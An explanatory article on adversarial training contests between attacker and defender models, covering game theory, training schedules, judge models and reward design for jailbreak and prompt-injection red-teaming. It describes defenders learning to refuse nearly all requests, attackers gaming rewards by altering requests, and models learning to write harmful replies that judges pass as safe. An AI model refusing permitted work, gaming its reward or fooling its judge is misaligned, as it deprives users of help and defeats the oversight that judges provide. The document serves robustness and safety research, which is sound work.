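# Adversarial contests between two AI models in which the loser is trained further: how they are built and what they show about robustness

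## What a contest between two models is, and the terms needed to follow it

An adversarial contest between two AI models is a training method in which one model, the attacker, learns to make another model, the defender, fail. Many papers call the attacker the adversary and the defender the victim. The developers then train the defender until it copes with the attacker, and the contest starts again. The method is used to find and repair weaknesses that ordinary testing misses. The developers hope to gain robustness, which is how well a model performs against the worst inputs or opponents it could meet, rather than typical ones. Much of the early work used board games and simulated robots. Research groups at Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have since built versions for language models, where failing can mean that a chatbot explains how to do something harmful.

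Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) ran one round of this kind of contest in *Adversarial Policies*, using a simulated game called You Shall Not Pass. Two humanoid robots start face to face. The runner wins by crossing a finish line, and the blocker wins if the runner fails to cross. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) had already trained the runner for *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, over at least 680 million time steps against a blocker that was also learning. That blocker stopped it in about 47% of games. Gleave and colleagues left the runner unchanged and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, which takes around eight hours on four processor cores. The new blocker won 86% of games without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

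A blocker that stayed limp won less than 1% of games, so lying down was not enough. The particular posture mattered because it affected what the runner observed. When the researchers replaced the runner's view of the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position, the runner won 99% of games against the same opponent.

In the defender's turn, the researchers trained the runner further against this blocker, and the blocker's win rate dropped to around 10%. In the attacker's turn that followed, they trained a new blocker against the improved runner. It won at least as often as the first one had, by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner.

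### The loop

Stripped of the robots, the procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the defender: fix its weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, so that it plays but does not learn.
2. Train the attacker against the frozen defender until it wins most matches or the computing budget runs out.
3. Freeze the attacker.
4. Train the defender against the frozen attacker, with some ordinary work mixed in, until its results stop improving.
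5. Go back to step 1 with the new defender, and stop after a set number of rounds or when neither side gains any more.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) calls this iterated adversarial training and applies it to KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. In round *n*, the defender *v*ₙ starts as a copy of the previous defender, *v*ₙ₋₁, and trains against a frozen copy of the previous attacker, *a*ₙ₋₁, until its win rate levels off. The attacker *a*ₙ then starts from *a*ₙ₋₁ and trains against the frozen *v*ₙ.

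In step 4, KataGo played only 18% of its training games against the attacker. It played the rest against itself to maintain its skill at ordinary Go. That precaution looks wise, because the runner lost its ability to play against a normal blocker when it was trained against the attacker alone. Even when it was trained against a random mixture of the attacker and the normal blocker, it lost to the normal blocker in 57% of games, up from 48%.

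*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the same routine as standard practice for language models: train an attacker to write hostile prompts, train the defender to resist them, and repeat. Most of these prompts are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection tries to override a model's legitimate instructions with text placed in material the model reads or in a lower-priority message. The training schedule varies between groups. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), for instance, the attacker gets two training jobs for every one the defender gets.

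Papers usually report results as an attack success rate, but they calculate it differently. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of harmful objectives for which the target model produces a harmful response. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes such training at production scale at OpenAI. It counts a test case as a success if at least one attack on it works, so an attacker with a hundred tries per case will score much higher on this measure than an attacker with one.

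### Terms from learning and game theory

In *reinforcement learning*, a model acts and receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts the model so that actions that earned high rewards become more likely. Nobody shows the model the right move, and the reward may come only at the end of the game.

The loop freezes one side because, while both players learn, each faces an environment that keeps changing. Once the defender stops learning, it becomes a fixed part of the attacker's environment, and the attacker has an ordinary single-player problem that standard methods can handle. Gleave and colleagues rely on this reduction, as do Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020).

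In a *zero-sum game*, such as Go, whatever one player gains the other loses. Many contests that look zero-sum are not quite, and the difference can change what an attacker learns. Bansal and colleagues gave a blocker +1000 if it stopped the runner and finished on its feet, but 0 if it stopped the runner and finished on the ground. The runner lost 1000 either way. Gleave and colleagues rewarded their attacker for any win, so it could earn a reward by lying down, which would have earned nothing under the original payoffs.

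Contests between language models are often deliberately not zero-sum. Paulus and colleagues point out that if the attacker's reward is the defender's with the sign flipped, the attacker can win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a good refusal. They argue that a defender trained on such attacks will not be robust. They instead reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Bullwinkel and colleagues keep the flipped sign for harmful requests but reward the defender separately for helpful answers to harmless ones. Without that second reward, the defender could score very well by refusing everything.

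Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A *best response* is the strategy that does best against a particular fixed opponent, so the best response to a player who always shows rock is paper. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In this game, both players show each sign with probability 1/3. The game's *value* is the average score a player can count on at equilibrium, which here is 0.

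*Exploitability* is how much a player loses, relative to equilibrium play, when it faces its best-responding opponent. In the notation of Timbers and colleagues, the shortfall of a strategy π is

$$\delta(\pi) = v^{*} - v\big(\pi,\, b(\pi)\big)$$

where *v*\* is the value of the game, *b*(π) is the best response to π, and *v*(π, *b*(π)) is what π earns against that response. Always showing rock has a shortfall of 0 − (−1) = 1. The even mixture has a shortfall of 0.

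Nobody can compute this number for a large game, because finding the exact best response means searching the whole tree of possible play, and Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ decision points. Researchers instead use step 2 of the loop, in which they freeze the player, train an attacker against it, and measure how badly the player loses. Gleave and colleagues state that this gives only a lower bound. The true best response might do more damage than the attacker that training found.

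Timbers and colleagues checked how loose the bound is in two games small enough for the exact answer to be computed. Against a player they had trained with a common reinforcement learning method, their learned attacker recovered about 93% of the true figure in Leduc poker, a toy version of poker, and about 97% in Liar's Dice. These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about Go or language models, where the space of possible attacks is vastly bigger. In the same experiment, after 100,000 games of training, the player was very slightly more exploitable than one that chose its moves at random, so learning to win evidently does not always make a player harder to exploit.

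Exploitability can also fail to distinguish a strong player from a weak one. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable, because a best response beats either of them every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how much training an attacker needs before it wins. Tseng and colleagues include this in their three-part definition of robustness for Go programs: the program should not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, a successful attacker should take a lot of computation to train, and extra thinking time during the game should help the program overcome its weaknesses.

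*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines *self-play* strictly, as training in which a model's opponent is itself or a past copy of itself. Wallace and colleagues also use the word for an attacker and a set of separate defenders that learn at the same time, and this looser usage is now common in work on language models. Self-play is appealing because the difficulty rises as the learner improves, and Bansal and colleagues observe that an opponent of about the learner's own strength presents the right challenge at every stage. The runner that collapsed at the sight of a body on the ground was trained this way, so an opponent can evidently match the learner's strength without showing it a wide range of behavior.

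*Adversarial training* means training a model on inputs or opponents chosen to make it fail. Step 4 of the loop is one round of this, and the whole loop is iterated adversarial training.

### The min-max objective

The standard mathematical statement of the defender's goal comes from work on image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" to a picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

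$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The expression is easiest to read from the inside out:

- *x* is an image and *y* its correct label.
- δ (delta) is a small change to the image, and 𝒮 is the set of changes that the rules permit, for example all those that alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount.
- *L* is the loss, a number that is large when the classifier gets the label badly wrong.
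- θ (theta) stands for the classifier's weights.
- 𝔼 with its subscript means the average over images and labels from the data source 𝒟.

The inner "max" is the attack, which finds the permitted change to each image that most increases the model's loss. The outer "min" is the defence, which chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that change.

When the attack comes from a second model, the maximum runs over that model's weights:

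$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,\,\phi,\,s)\big]$$

Here φ (phi) stands for the attacker's weights and *s* for the starting situation, such as an opening position or a harmful request. *L* is now the defender's loss in the match that follows. In the system of Bullwinkel and colleagues, *L* corresponds to a judge model's score, between 0 and 1, for how fully the defender's answer satisfies the harmful request. The maximum is now outside the average because a single attacker model must handle every starting situation, whereas the image attack looks for a separate δ for each picture.

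If the inner maximum is exact and the resulting loss is close to zero, no permitted attack works, because the maximum covers all of them. Mądry and colleagues rightly emphasize this guarantee, but training finds an attack without proving that it is the worst one. When both players are learning models, the order in which they commit may also matter. In theory, the order makes no difference in a two-player zero-sum game, because the min-max and the max-min have the same value. But *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the classical conditions for swapping the two do not hold for a game between two neural networks, and neither do those for reaching the overall solution. Alternating between attacker and defender is therefore a practical approximation with no general proof behind it. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021),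 if each side keeps playing a best response to the other and the strategies stop changing, the final pair is a Nash equilibrium. However, the strategies may keep changing indefinitely.

### Two older meanings of "adversarial"

The min-max form and the word "adversarial" were both used in earlier work that is easy to confuse with contests of this kind. In 2014 Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained one network to produce artificial data, such as images, and a second to tell that data from real samples. The training alternates between the two networks, much as in the loop above, but the aim is to produce convincing data. In the ideal case it ends when the second network can do no better than assign every sample a probability of one half of being real. Goodfellow and colleagues warned readers not to confuse their method with adversarial examples,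 the slightly altered images that a classifier gets wrong. Mądry and colleagues trained networks to resist such examples. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept an accuracy of more than 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on a harder set of small photographs. They aimed for robustness, but their attack was a fixed procedure that followed the slope of the loss and learned nothing from one image to the next. In a contest between two models, the attacker also learns, so it can develop a strategy, reuse it on new cases, and look for another when the defender adapts.

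### What a win in the next match means

A defender's recovery is hard to interpret because the attacker can look for another strategy. A defender that loses one match and wins the next may have become robust or may only have learned to beat this opponent, and both would produce the same score. The runner that cut its attacker's win rate from 87% to around 10% might have learned a steadier way of running, or it might just have become used to the way this particular attacker lies in a heap.

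The way to tell them apart is to train a fresh attacker, one that took no part in the defender's training, against the finished and frozen defender. The runner did badly on this test, since the new blocker won at least as often as the old one. But the first blocker had won by confusing the runner from a distance, whereas the new one had to get in its way physically. Gleave and colleagues saw this as some progress and a sign that repeated training might protect against a range of attackers. That hope is reasonable, but it rests on one extra round of training in one simulated game. When Tseng and colleagues gave a Go program nine rounds of this kind of training, a fresh attacker still beat it.

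## Which model is trained, and when

The loop does not specify how long to train one model before switching to the other. Developers have four main options: train the loser until it wins, switch models after a fixed number of steps, train both at once, or have one model play both roles. The schedule affects how much computing power the contest uses, and a bad schedule can leave a model with nothing to learn from.

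### Training the loser until it wins

The most direct rule is to freeze whichever model is winning and train the other until its win rate passes a threshold:

```
attacker, defender = starting models
for round in 1 .. max_rounds:
    play test games between attacker and defender
    winner, loser = models with the higher and lower win rate
    freeze winner
    steps = 0
    while win_rate(loser, winner) < threshold and steps < budget:
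        play a batch of games between loser and winner
        update the loser's weights from the results
        steps = steps + 1
    if win_rate(loser, winner) < threshold:
        stop                  # the loser could not catch up
```

If the loser trains until its win rate passes a threshold above 50%, it becomes the winner and the other model trains next. This gives more training to whichever model is struggling. The drawbacks are that only one model learns from each game and that checking win rates requires extra games.

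Those checks need to include many games. If the threshold is 60% and each check consists of 100 games, a model that really wins half its games has about a 3% chance of passing any one check by luck, and it will probably pass at least one of 30 checks. Tseng and colleagues instead trained their Go defender until its win rate levelled off.

Many developers go through the loop only once. They train an attacker against the original defender, collect the attacks that worked, and train the defender on them. This takes little compute, but the attacker's win rate is a poor predictor of how much the defender will improve. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two existing ways of training a prompt-injection attacker against the same small language model. One attacker succeeded in 68.75% of its attempts during training and the other in 33.39%. Yet the defender trained on the more successful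 attacker's output did worse afterwards. The strongest of three unfamiliar attacks beat it 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the other defender. He, Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to attackers that find one trick and keep rewording it. The comparison covers only two attackers and one model, but it shows that training on a more successful attacker's output does not always produce a more robust defender.

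### Swapping after a fixed number of steps

The second schedule switches which model is trained at a fixed interval, whatever the score. Bullwinkel and colleagues switch every ten training steps, so neither model trains for long against an opponent that has stopped changing. Developers don't need to run win-rate checks, but they have to choose the interval, and the schedule doesn't correct an imbalance between the models.

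*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports an imbalance of this kind. In each round, the attacker's weights could change up to 128 times, while the defender's changed about 12 times. After 12 rounds, 57% to 65% of the attacker's training attempts succeeded, compared with 51% to 67% in a parallel run where the defender never trained. The defender's training turns evidently did little to hold this attacker back, although Tava notes that longer turns might have.

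The same two runs give some evidence of how freezing the defender affects the attacker. Tava measured how much the attacks on a given request varied, as a fraction of their variety before training. After 12 rounds of attacker training, the fraction was 0.50 against the frozen defender and 0.89 against the defender that was trained after every second attacker round. After 24 rounds, it was 0.52 and 0.55. Training both models in turn therefore seems to have delayed the loss of variety without preventing it. Even the delay is uncertain, because there was only one run of each kind and the two had already diverged before the first defender update could have had any effect.

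### Training both at once

If both models update after every batch of games, both learn from every game. However, the developers have to hold both models in memory, along with everything needed to train them, and neither model trains against a fixed opponent, as it would if the other were frozen. This schedule also can't give extra training time to a model that falls behind, so if the attacker pulls ahead early, it may stay ahead, as it did in the wind-farm experiment described below.

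### One model in both roles

A single model can play both attacker and defender under different instructions, which takes the least memory. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train language models this way in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. The difficulty is that the same weights receive opposite rewards. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) describes a similar system, in which both rewards affect the shared weights at the same time.

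Liu and colleagues found it critical to compare attacks only with other attacks, and defences only with other defences. If the attacker is winning 90% of matches and all the results are pooled, nearly every attack looks better than average and nearly every defence looks worse, regardless of how good each attempt is.

A compromise between using one model for both roles and using two is to freeze one base model and attach two small sets of extra weights, known as LoRA adapters, one for each role. The roles then share most of the memory, but training one cannot overwrite the other. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used this arrangement in *Reflections and Fragments*, and both roles improved.

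### Why a side that always loses stops learning

All four schedules run into trouble when one side loses nearly every match. Suppose a model scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and wins with probability *p*. Its average score is *p*, so a win lies 1 − *p* above the average and a loss lies *p* below it. The variance of the score is therefore

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, the variance of a model's score is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its win rate. This is 0.25 at a 50% win rate and about 0.01 at 1%. The variance matters because reinforcement learning works by comparing attempts, and there is almost nothing to compare when almost every attempt gets the same score. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025), which concerns language models that write and run code, proves that the expected squared size of the reward-driven part of an update has an upper limit proportional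 to *p*(1 − *p*).

The problem is especially plain in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind many of the recent contests between language models. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ. The algorithm then calculates an "advantage" for each attempt:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

*r̄* is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of those rewards. Training raises the probability of the words in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. A clipping rule limits the incentive for large changes in one update, and a penalty discourages large departures from the original model.

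Dividing by σ helps when wins are rare. A single win among eight attempts gets an advantage of about 2.6, compared with 1 for each win in an evenly split group. But if all eight attempts fail, every *r*ᵢ equals the average, the advantages are all zero, and the group teaches the model nothing. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, give the probability that a group of *K* attempts contains at least one win and one loss:

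$$1-(1-p)^K-p^K$$

For groups of eight, this works out as follows:

| Win rate | Variance of one result | Groups with something to learn from |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 57% |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.8% |

Real runs do somewhat worse than the formula suggests, because some tasks are harder than others. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the attacker made 16 attempts per harmful request, and its median success rate over the first three updates was 4.2%. Of the groups of 16 attempts, 39% contained both wins and losses, compared with the roughly half expected if all the requests had been equally hard. By the last three updates, the success rate had risen to 40% and the share of mixed groups to 89%.

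Both formulas give the same answer for *p* and 1 − *p*, so a model that always wins stops learning too. To keep learning, a defender therefore needs an attacker that sometimes wins. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) shows that a success rate of 50% is best on several measures of the learning signal. This is a target for the difficulty of training, and the finished defender should lose less often.

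### Giving the loser something to learn from

When an attacker never wins, and so has no successes to learn from, one remedy is to train it against a weaker opponent first. Yin and colleagues trained a small attacker model to carry out prompt injections against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra. It never succeeded when they trained it directly against either one. They then trained it against GPT-5-nano, followed by Luna and finally Terra. The finished attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8% of test cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra.

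The choice of intermediate opponents matters. An attacker that began with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano reached only 1.4% against Luna, and one that skipped Luna reached only 1.6% against Terra. Yin and colleagues recommend testing the frozen attacker on each new opponent before training against it, and going ahead only if it wins at least occasionally. This test seems worthwhile because it takes far less compute than a failed training run. The opponents in these experiments were never trained, so the results cover only the attacker's side of a contest.

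A second remedy is partial credit. *Learning to Inject* (2026) keeps the best attack found so far and asks another model whether each new attempt looks more promising. Two failed attacks can then receive different scores. Bullwinkel and colleagues have a judge model rate the defender's answer from 0 to 10 for relevance to the request (*a*), harmful content (*c*) and detail (*d*), and calculate the attack reward as

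$$\frac{a(c+d)}{200}$$

An answer that is relevant (rated 8) but mild (2) and vague (3) earns the attacker 0.2 instead of nothing. The attacker's prompt also gets a score, which gives the attacker some guidance even when the defender refuses every time. But partial credit depends on how the judge scores progress, and an attack that looks nearly successful may not be close to working.

The third remedy is to train the attacker before the contest begins. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that if both models start untrained, the defender dominates, because resisting weak attacks is easier than devising strong ones.

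### Alternating phases with GRPO

Bullwinkel and colleagues combined these approaches. They first trained attackers with 7 billion and 14 billion weights alone against a frozen GPT-4.1. Each attacker then faced a 7-billion-weight defender, Qwen2.5-7B, in a contest of up to 500 steps. In the defender's training phases, half of the requests were harmful and half were harmless, so that the defender could not do well by refusing everything.

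The attacker scored well at first. The defender then improved, and the scores rose and fell until they settled after about 500 steps. The researchers kept the version of the defender from when the attack reward first levelled off, because they thought further training would only fit it more closely to one attacker's patterns of attack.

They tested the finished defenders on standard sets of prompts. The first four rows show how often attacks succeeded, so lower is better. Higher is better in the remaining rows.

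| Test | Original defender | After the 7B attacker | After the 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful requests | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| DAN jailbreaks | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | 99.2% | 95.6% | 88.8% |
| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 95.6% | 95.6% | 93.6% |
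| MMLU, general knowledge | 73.5% | 73.4% | 73.3% |

The larger attacker produced the safer defender on all four safety tests, but that defender was also more cautious and refused about 11% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak. General knowledge hardly changed. The improvement was smallest on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks from outside the contest, and the researchers suspect this is because their attacker used a narrow range of strategies. Each attacker in this table had only one run. The test prompts are also fixed, so they cannot adapt to the defender as a new attacker would.

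The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered, running each version three times for 300 steps. Without the attacker's early training, the average success rate of WildJailbreak attacks rose from 21.8% to 32.1%, and the standard deviation between runs rose from 5.4 to 16.9 points. Training the attacker early seems to make the results more reliable as well as better on average.

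The evidence on the swapping interval is much weaker. Swapping after every step instead of every ten raised the success rate from 4.9% to 6.0% on HarmBench and from 22.9% to 28.2% on DAN, but both differences are smaller than the standard deviation across the three runs.

### Three schedules on two wind turbines

*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) compared training schedules directly. A wind turbine leaves slower air behind it, which reduces the power of any turbine downwind. Turning the front turbine slightly away from the wind costs it some power, but can push the slow air to one side and raise the total. The defender is a controller that decides how far to turn each of two simulated turbines. Its reward is the farm's power relative to a baseline in which neither turbine is turned away from the wind.

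The attacker falsifies the sensor readings. It receives the true state of the farm, while the controller receives only the altered values, and its reward is the negative of the controller's. To keep the errors physically plausible, the researchers limited them to 4 metres per second for wind speed, 10 degrees for wind direction, 20 degrees for the turbine's angle and half a megawatt for power. Each error could also change by no more than a tenth of its maximum every ten seconds.

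They tried three schedules, with 250,000 time steps of training per iteration:

- In the "Arms Race", each new controller trains only against the latest attacker, and the next attacker trains against that controller.
- In "Synthetic Self Play", each new controller trains against a random choice from all the earlier attackers.
- In "Self-Play", the controller and attacker train at the same time.

The researchers then played the strongest controller and attacker from each schedule against one another, along with a controller trained only on random sensor noise. The Arms Race controller did best, producing 7.9% more power than the baseline even in its worst match. The other controllers' worst results were 32% and 39% below the baseline, with the 39% loss coming from the controller trained on noise.

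One match shows how such a large loss can happen. A Self-Play attacker made the rear turbine's power appear to be zero and altered other readings to be consistent with that. The noise-trained controller responded with turns so extreme that they would probably break a real turbine. Against the same attacker, the Arms Race controller produced 15.76% more power than the baseline.

These results do not establish that the Arms Race is the best schedule. The researchers chose the winning controller, the seventh in its series, because it had the highest average score against all the attackers. They used the same five wind conditions to choose it and to report its results, and each test lasted only 2,000 simulated seconds. The best of many controllers on five tests will usually look better than it is. Quick and colleagues also warn that a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance events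 in a training run, would almost certainly give different results.

The Arms Race series as a whole was also much less impressive than its best member. Its attackers consistently dominated the controllers with the same number, which they had trained against. Few of its controllers beat the baseline against a broad range of attackers. The reported worst case covers only the handful of attackers in the final comparison, so it is weak evidence of how well the seventh controller would withstand a new attacker.

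Training against attackers also made controllers worse at their ordinary job. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, when a model loses an old skill while learning a new one. The Arms Race controllers' performance with accurate sensors fell to its lowest point at the fourth iteration and later recovered, but the ninth controller had again effectively forgotten how to work with accurate sensors. The Synthetic Self Play controllers did best with accurate sensors in nearly every iteration, but they also forgot after the eighth. A developer who kept the last controller from either series could easily have ended up with a bad one.

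The ranking of the attackers depends on the measure. The Arms Race produced the strongest attacker in the final comparison between selected models. But Self-Play's attackers were by far the strongest on average against all the controllers, and they did the most damage to a separate controller that used a conventional wind simulation instead of a trained network. Self-Play settled into a state where its attacker dominated, so it may be a good way to produce attackers even if its controllers are weak. However, Self-Play ran one simulation at a time while the other schedules ran six in parallel, which may account for some of the difference.

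The conventional controller deserves more attention than the study gives it. The researchers built it so that false readings could at worst reduce its performance to the baseline, and in four of the attack conditions it performed very close to that level. It gained little under attack, but the design ruled out a 39% loss. For a real wind farm, a hard limit on how far the turbines may turn looks like a sensible first defence, with adversarial training added to it.

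### Changing the system instead of the model

A contest can also improve a defence without training any model. In *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent attacks a system and another repairs it, then the process repeats on the repaired system. Both agents start afresh each round with the same weights, and only the system, with its new code or rules, carries over.

In the first experiment, the system was a web application for managing a pharmacy, with ten known vulnerabilities. The attacking agent probed it and wrote a report on what it found. The defending agent used the report to locate the vulnerabilities, changed the code, and restarted the application to check that it still worked. The contest ended after five rounds, or earlier if neither agent found anything new, a repair step failed to run, or the number of vulnerabilities stopped changing.

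The defender had fixed 80% of the vulnerabilities without breaking the application by the third round and 90% by the fifth. Huang and colleagues compared this with a group of cooperating agents. In up to 60% of cases, those agents stopped an attack only by damaging the service, for example by deleting important files. The defender in the contest never did this. The researchers credit the attacker's reports, from which the defender learned exactly what to repair. That is plausible, but the test covered ten vulnerabilities in one application, so each accounts for ten percentage points.

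The second experiment pitted a jailbreaking agent against a guardrail, a separate filter that blocks harmful exchanges according to written rules. After each round, the defending agent added rules based on the attacks that had got through. Over four rounds, the share of new attacks that the guardrail stopped rose from 0% to 45%, and the average number of turns an attacker needed to succeed rose from 1.5 to about 11. The guardrail still blocked very few harmless requests. It was not yet a strong defence, since more than half of the attacks still succeeded in the end.

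Later versions of the guardrail also did better against attacks from earlier rounds, unlike the wind-farm controllers, which lost earlier skills. Adding a rule leaves the old rules in place, whereas training a network changes weights that its earlier skills may depend on. The guardrail also improved on attacks from outside the contest, although it had little room to improve on JailbreakBench, one of the four test sets, where its success rate rose from 96% to 99%.

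This approach requires no training, and a single successful attack can be enough to guide a repair, whereas a reinforcement learner may need hundreds of attempts to learn as much from a rare win. But the agents never become more skilled. The attacker can find only the weaknesses that its underlying model can already find, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how well that model reasons.

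## How a match between two language models is scored

Unlike a game of Go, a conversation has no rules for determining who lost. Someone has to read the defender's reply and decide whether the attack succeeded. A training run produces far too many replies for people to read, so developers use a third model as the judge. The judge may be a classifier built to recognize harmful text or a general chat model with grading instructions. Because its verdicts become the players' rewards, the players can learn to exploit any mistake it makes regularly.

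Those mistakes can be large. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several judges with the majority votes of human readers on 596 replies. A dedicated classifier had a recall of 97.4%, meaning that it caught that share of the harmful replies, and a precision of 83.5%, meaning that this share of the replies it flagged really were harmful. Three chat models acting as judges had a precision of 81% to 94%, but their recall ranged from 6% to 65%. The attack success rate that a judge reports is

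$$\text{reported rate} = \text{true rate} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

On these replies, the classifier would overestimate the rate of harmful replies by about 17%, while the worst chat model's estimate would be less than a tenth of the true rate. A defender trained with that chat model as its judge would go unpenalized for nearly every harmful reply.

Judge errors matter more when the attacker has many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, an attacker with 100 tries has an 87% chance of being credited with at least one success, even if every reply is harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns about this accumulation and argues that it is unclear whether newer attacks succeed more often or are just better at exploiting judges.

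### Four ways for the score to go wrong

If every request in training is harmful, a defender can get a perfect score by refusing everything. Paulus and colleagues tested a published defence called LifelongSA that came close to doing this. It gave harmful replies to only 0.1% of the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak, a public collection of prompts, but it also answered only 11.2% of the harmless requests.

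An attacker can score an undeserved win by changing the request it was given. If its task is to disguise a request for malware, it may ask for something harmless instead, and a judge that checks only whether the defender complied will count this as a win for the attacker. Similarly, an attacker that earns points when the defender refuses a harmless request can turn the request into a harmful one, which the defender should refuse.

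The attacker can also win by provoking gibberish, as mentioned earlier, if it scores whenever the defender's reply is bad.

Finally, either side can exploit the judge. The defender can learn to write harmful replies that the judge passes as safe, and the attacker can learn to provoke replies that only sound harmful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* showed that the first is possible by altering harmful replies until the judges it tested changed their verdicts. Two people checked 80 of the altered replies and found that all 80 still contained the harmful content.

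### Self-RedTeam: three labels and a reward

Liu and colleagues designed their system, Self-RedTeam, with the first two failures in mind. One model plays both roles, and a match runs as follows:

1. The system draws a seed prompt, which is a plain request, from a set of 26,000. Half are harmful and half are harmless requests of a similar form. One harmful seed asks for a program that deletes government files, and its harmless counterpart asks for a program that reads public ones.
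2. The attacker rewrites the seed. It should make a harmful request harder to recognize without changing its purpose, and make a harmless request look suspicious while keeping it innocent. Half of the seeds skip this step and go to the defender unchanged.
3. The defender sees only the resulting prompt and replies. Both roles reason privately before they write, and neither sees the other's reasoning.
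4. The judge, a classifier called WildGuard with 7 billion weights, answers three yes-or-no questions. Is the prompt harmful? Is the reply harmful? Is the reply a refusal?
5. The system converts the three labels into rewards and updates the model.

The defender's reward from the match has two parts. It gains an amount *r*\_harm if its reply is harmless and loses the same amount if the reply is harmful. It also gains *r*\_refusal for refusing a harmful prompt or for not refusing a harmless one, and loses that amount if it gets this the wrong way round. The attacker receives the negative of both. If each part is worth one point, the payoffs are:

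| Prompt, as labelled by the judge | Defender's reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | 0 | 0 |

The attacker also receives a reward if the judge gives its rewrite the same label as the seed, harmful or harmless, and an equal penalty if the labels differ. Both roles receive a further reward for following the required format, but the examples below leave out that reward.

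If the attacker rewrites the harmful seed about deleting government files as a longer request with the same aim, and the judge labels the rewrite harmful, the attacker gains one point for keeping the seed's label. If the defender then refuses, it gets +2 and the attacker gets −2 + 1 = −1. If the defender writes the program, it gets −2 and the attacker gets 2 + 1 = 3. If the attacker instead makes the request harmless, it loses one point for changing the label. When the defender answers that request, it gets +2 and the attacker gets −2 − 1 = −3.

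The attacker rewrites the harmless seed about reading public files so that it resembles a hacking request but still asks only for public information. If the defender answers normally, it gets +2 and the attacker gets −1. If the defender is fooled and refuses, it gains one point for a harmless reply and loses one for an unnecessary refusal, for a total of 0. The attacker then gets 0 + 1 = 1.

These rewards only weakly discourage a defender from refusing everything. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, constant refusal averages 1 point per match, compared with 2 for perfect play and 0 for answering everything. The rewards also favor refusal when the defender's estimate of harm is uncertain. If it estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful as *q*, and answering a harmful prompt would produce a harmful reply, refusing earns 2*q* on average and answering earns 2 − 4*q*,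 so refusing is better once *q* exceeds one third. For other reward sizes the threshold is *r*\_refusal / (*r*\_harm + 2*r*\_refusal), which is always below one half.

The check on the attacker's rewrite is also fairly loose, because it compares only the labels (harmful or harmless) of the seed and the rewrite. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the seed asks what led to the rise of the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, and the rewrite asks which "cryptic prophecy" set off the civil war. The rewrite should pass because both questions are harmless, even though they ask different things. An attacker can likewise replace one harmful request with another that is more likely to get through.

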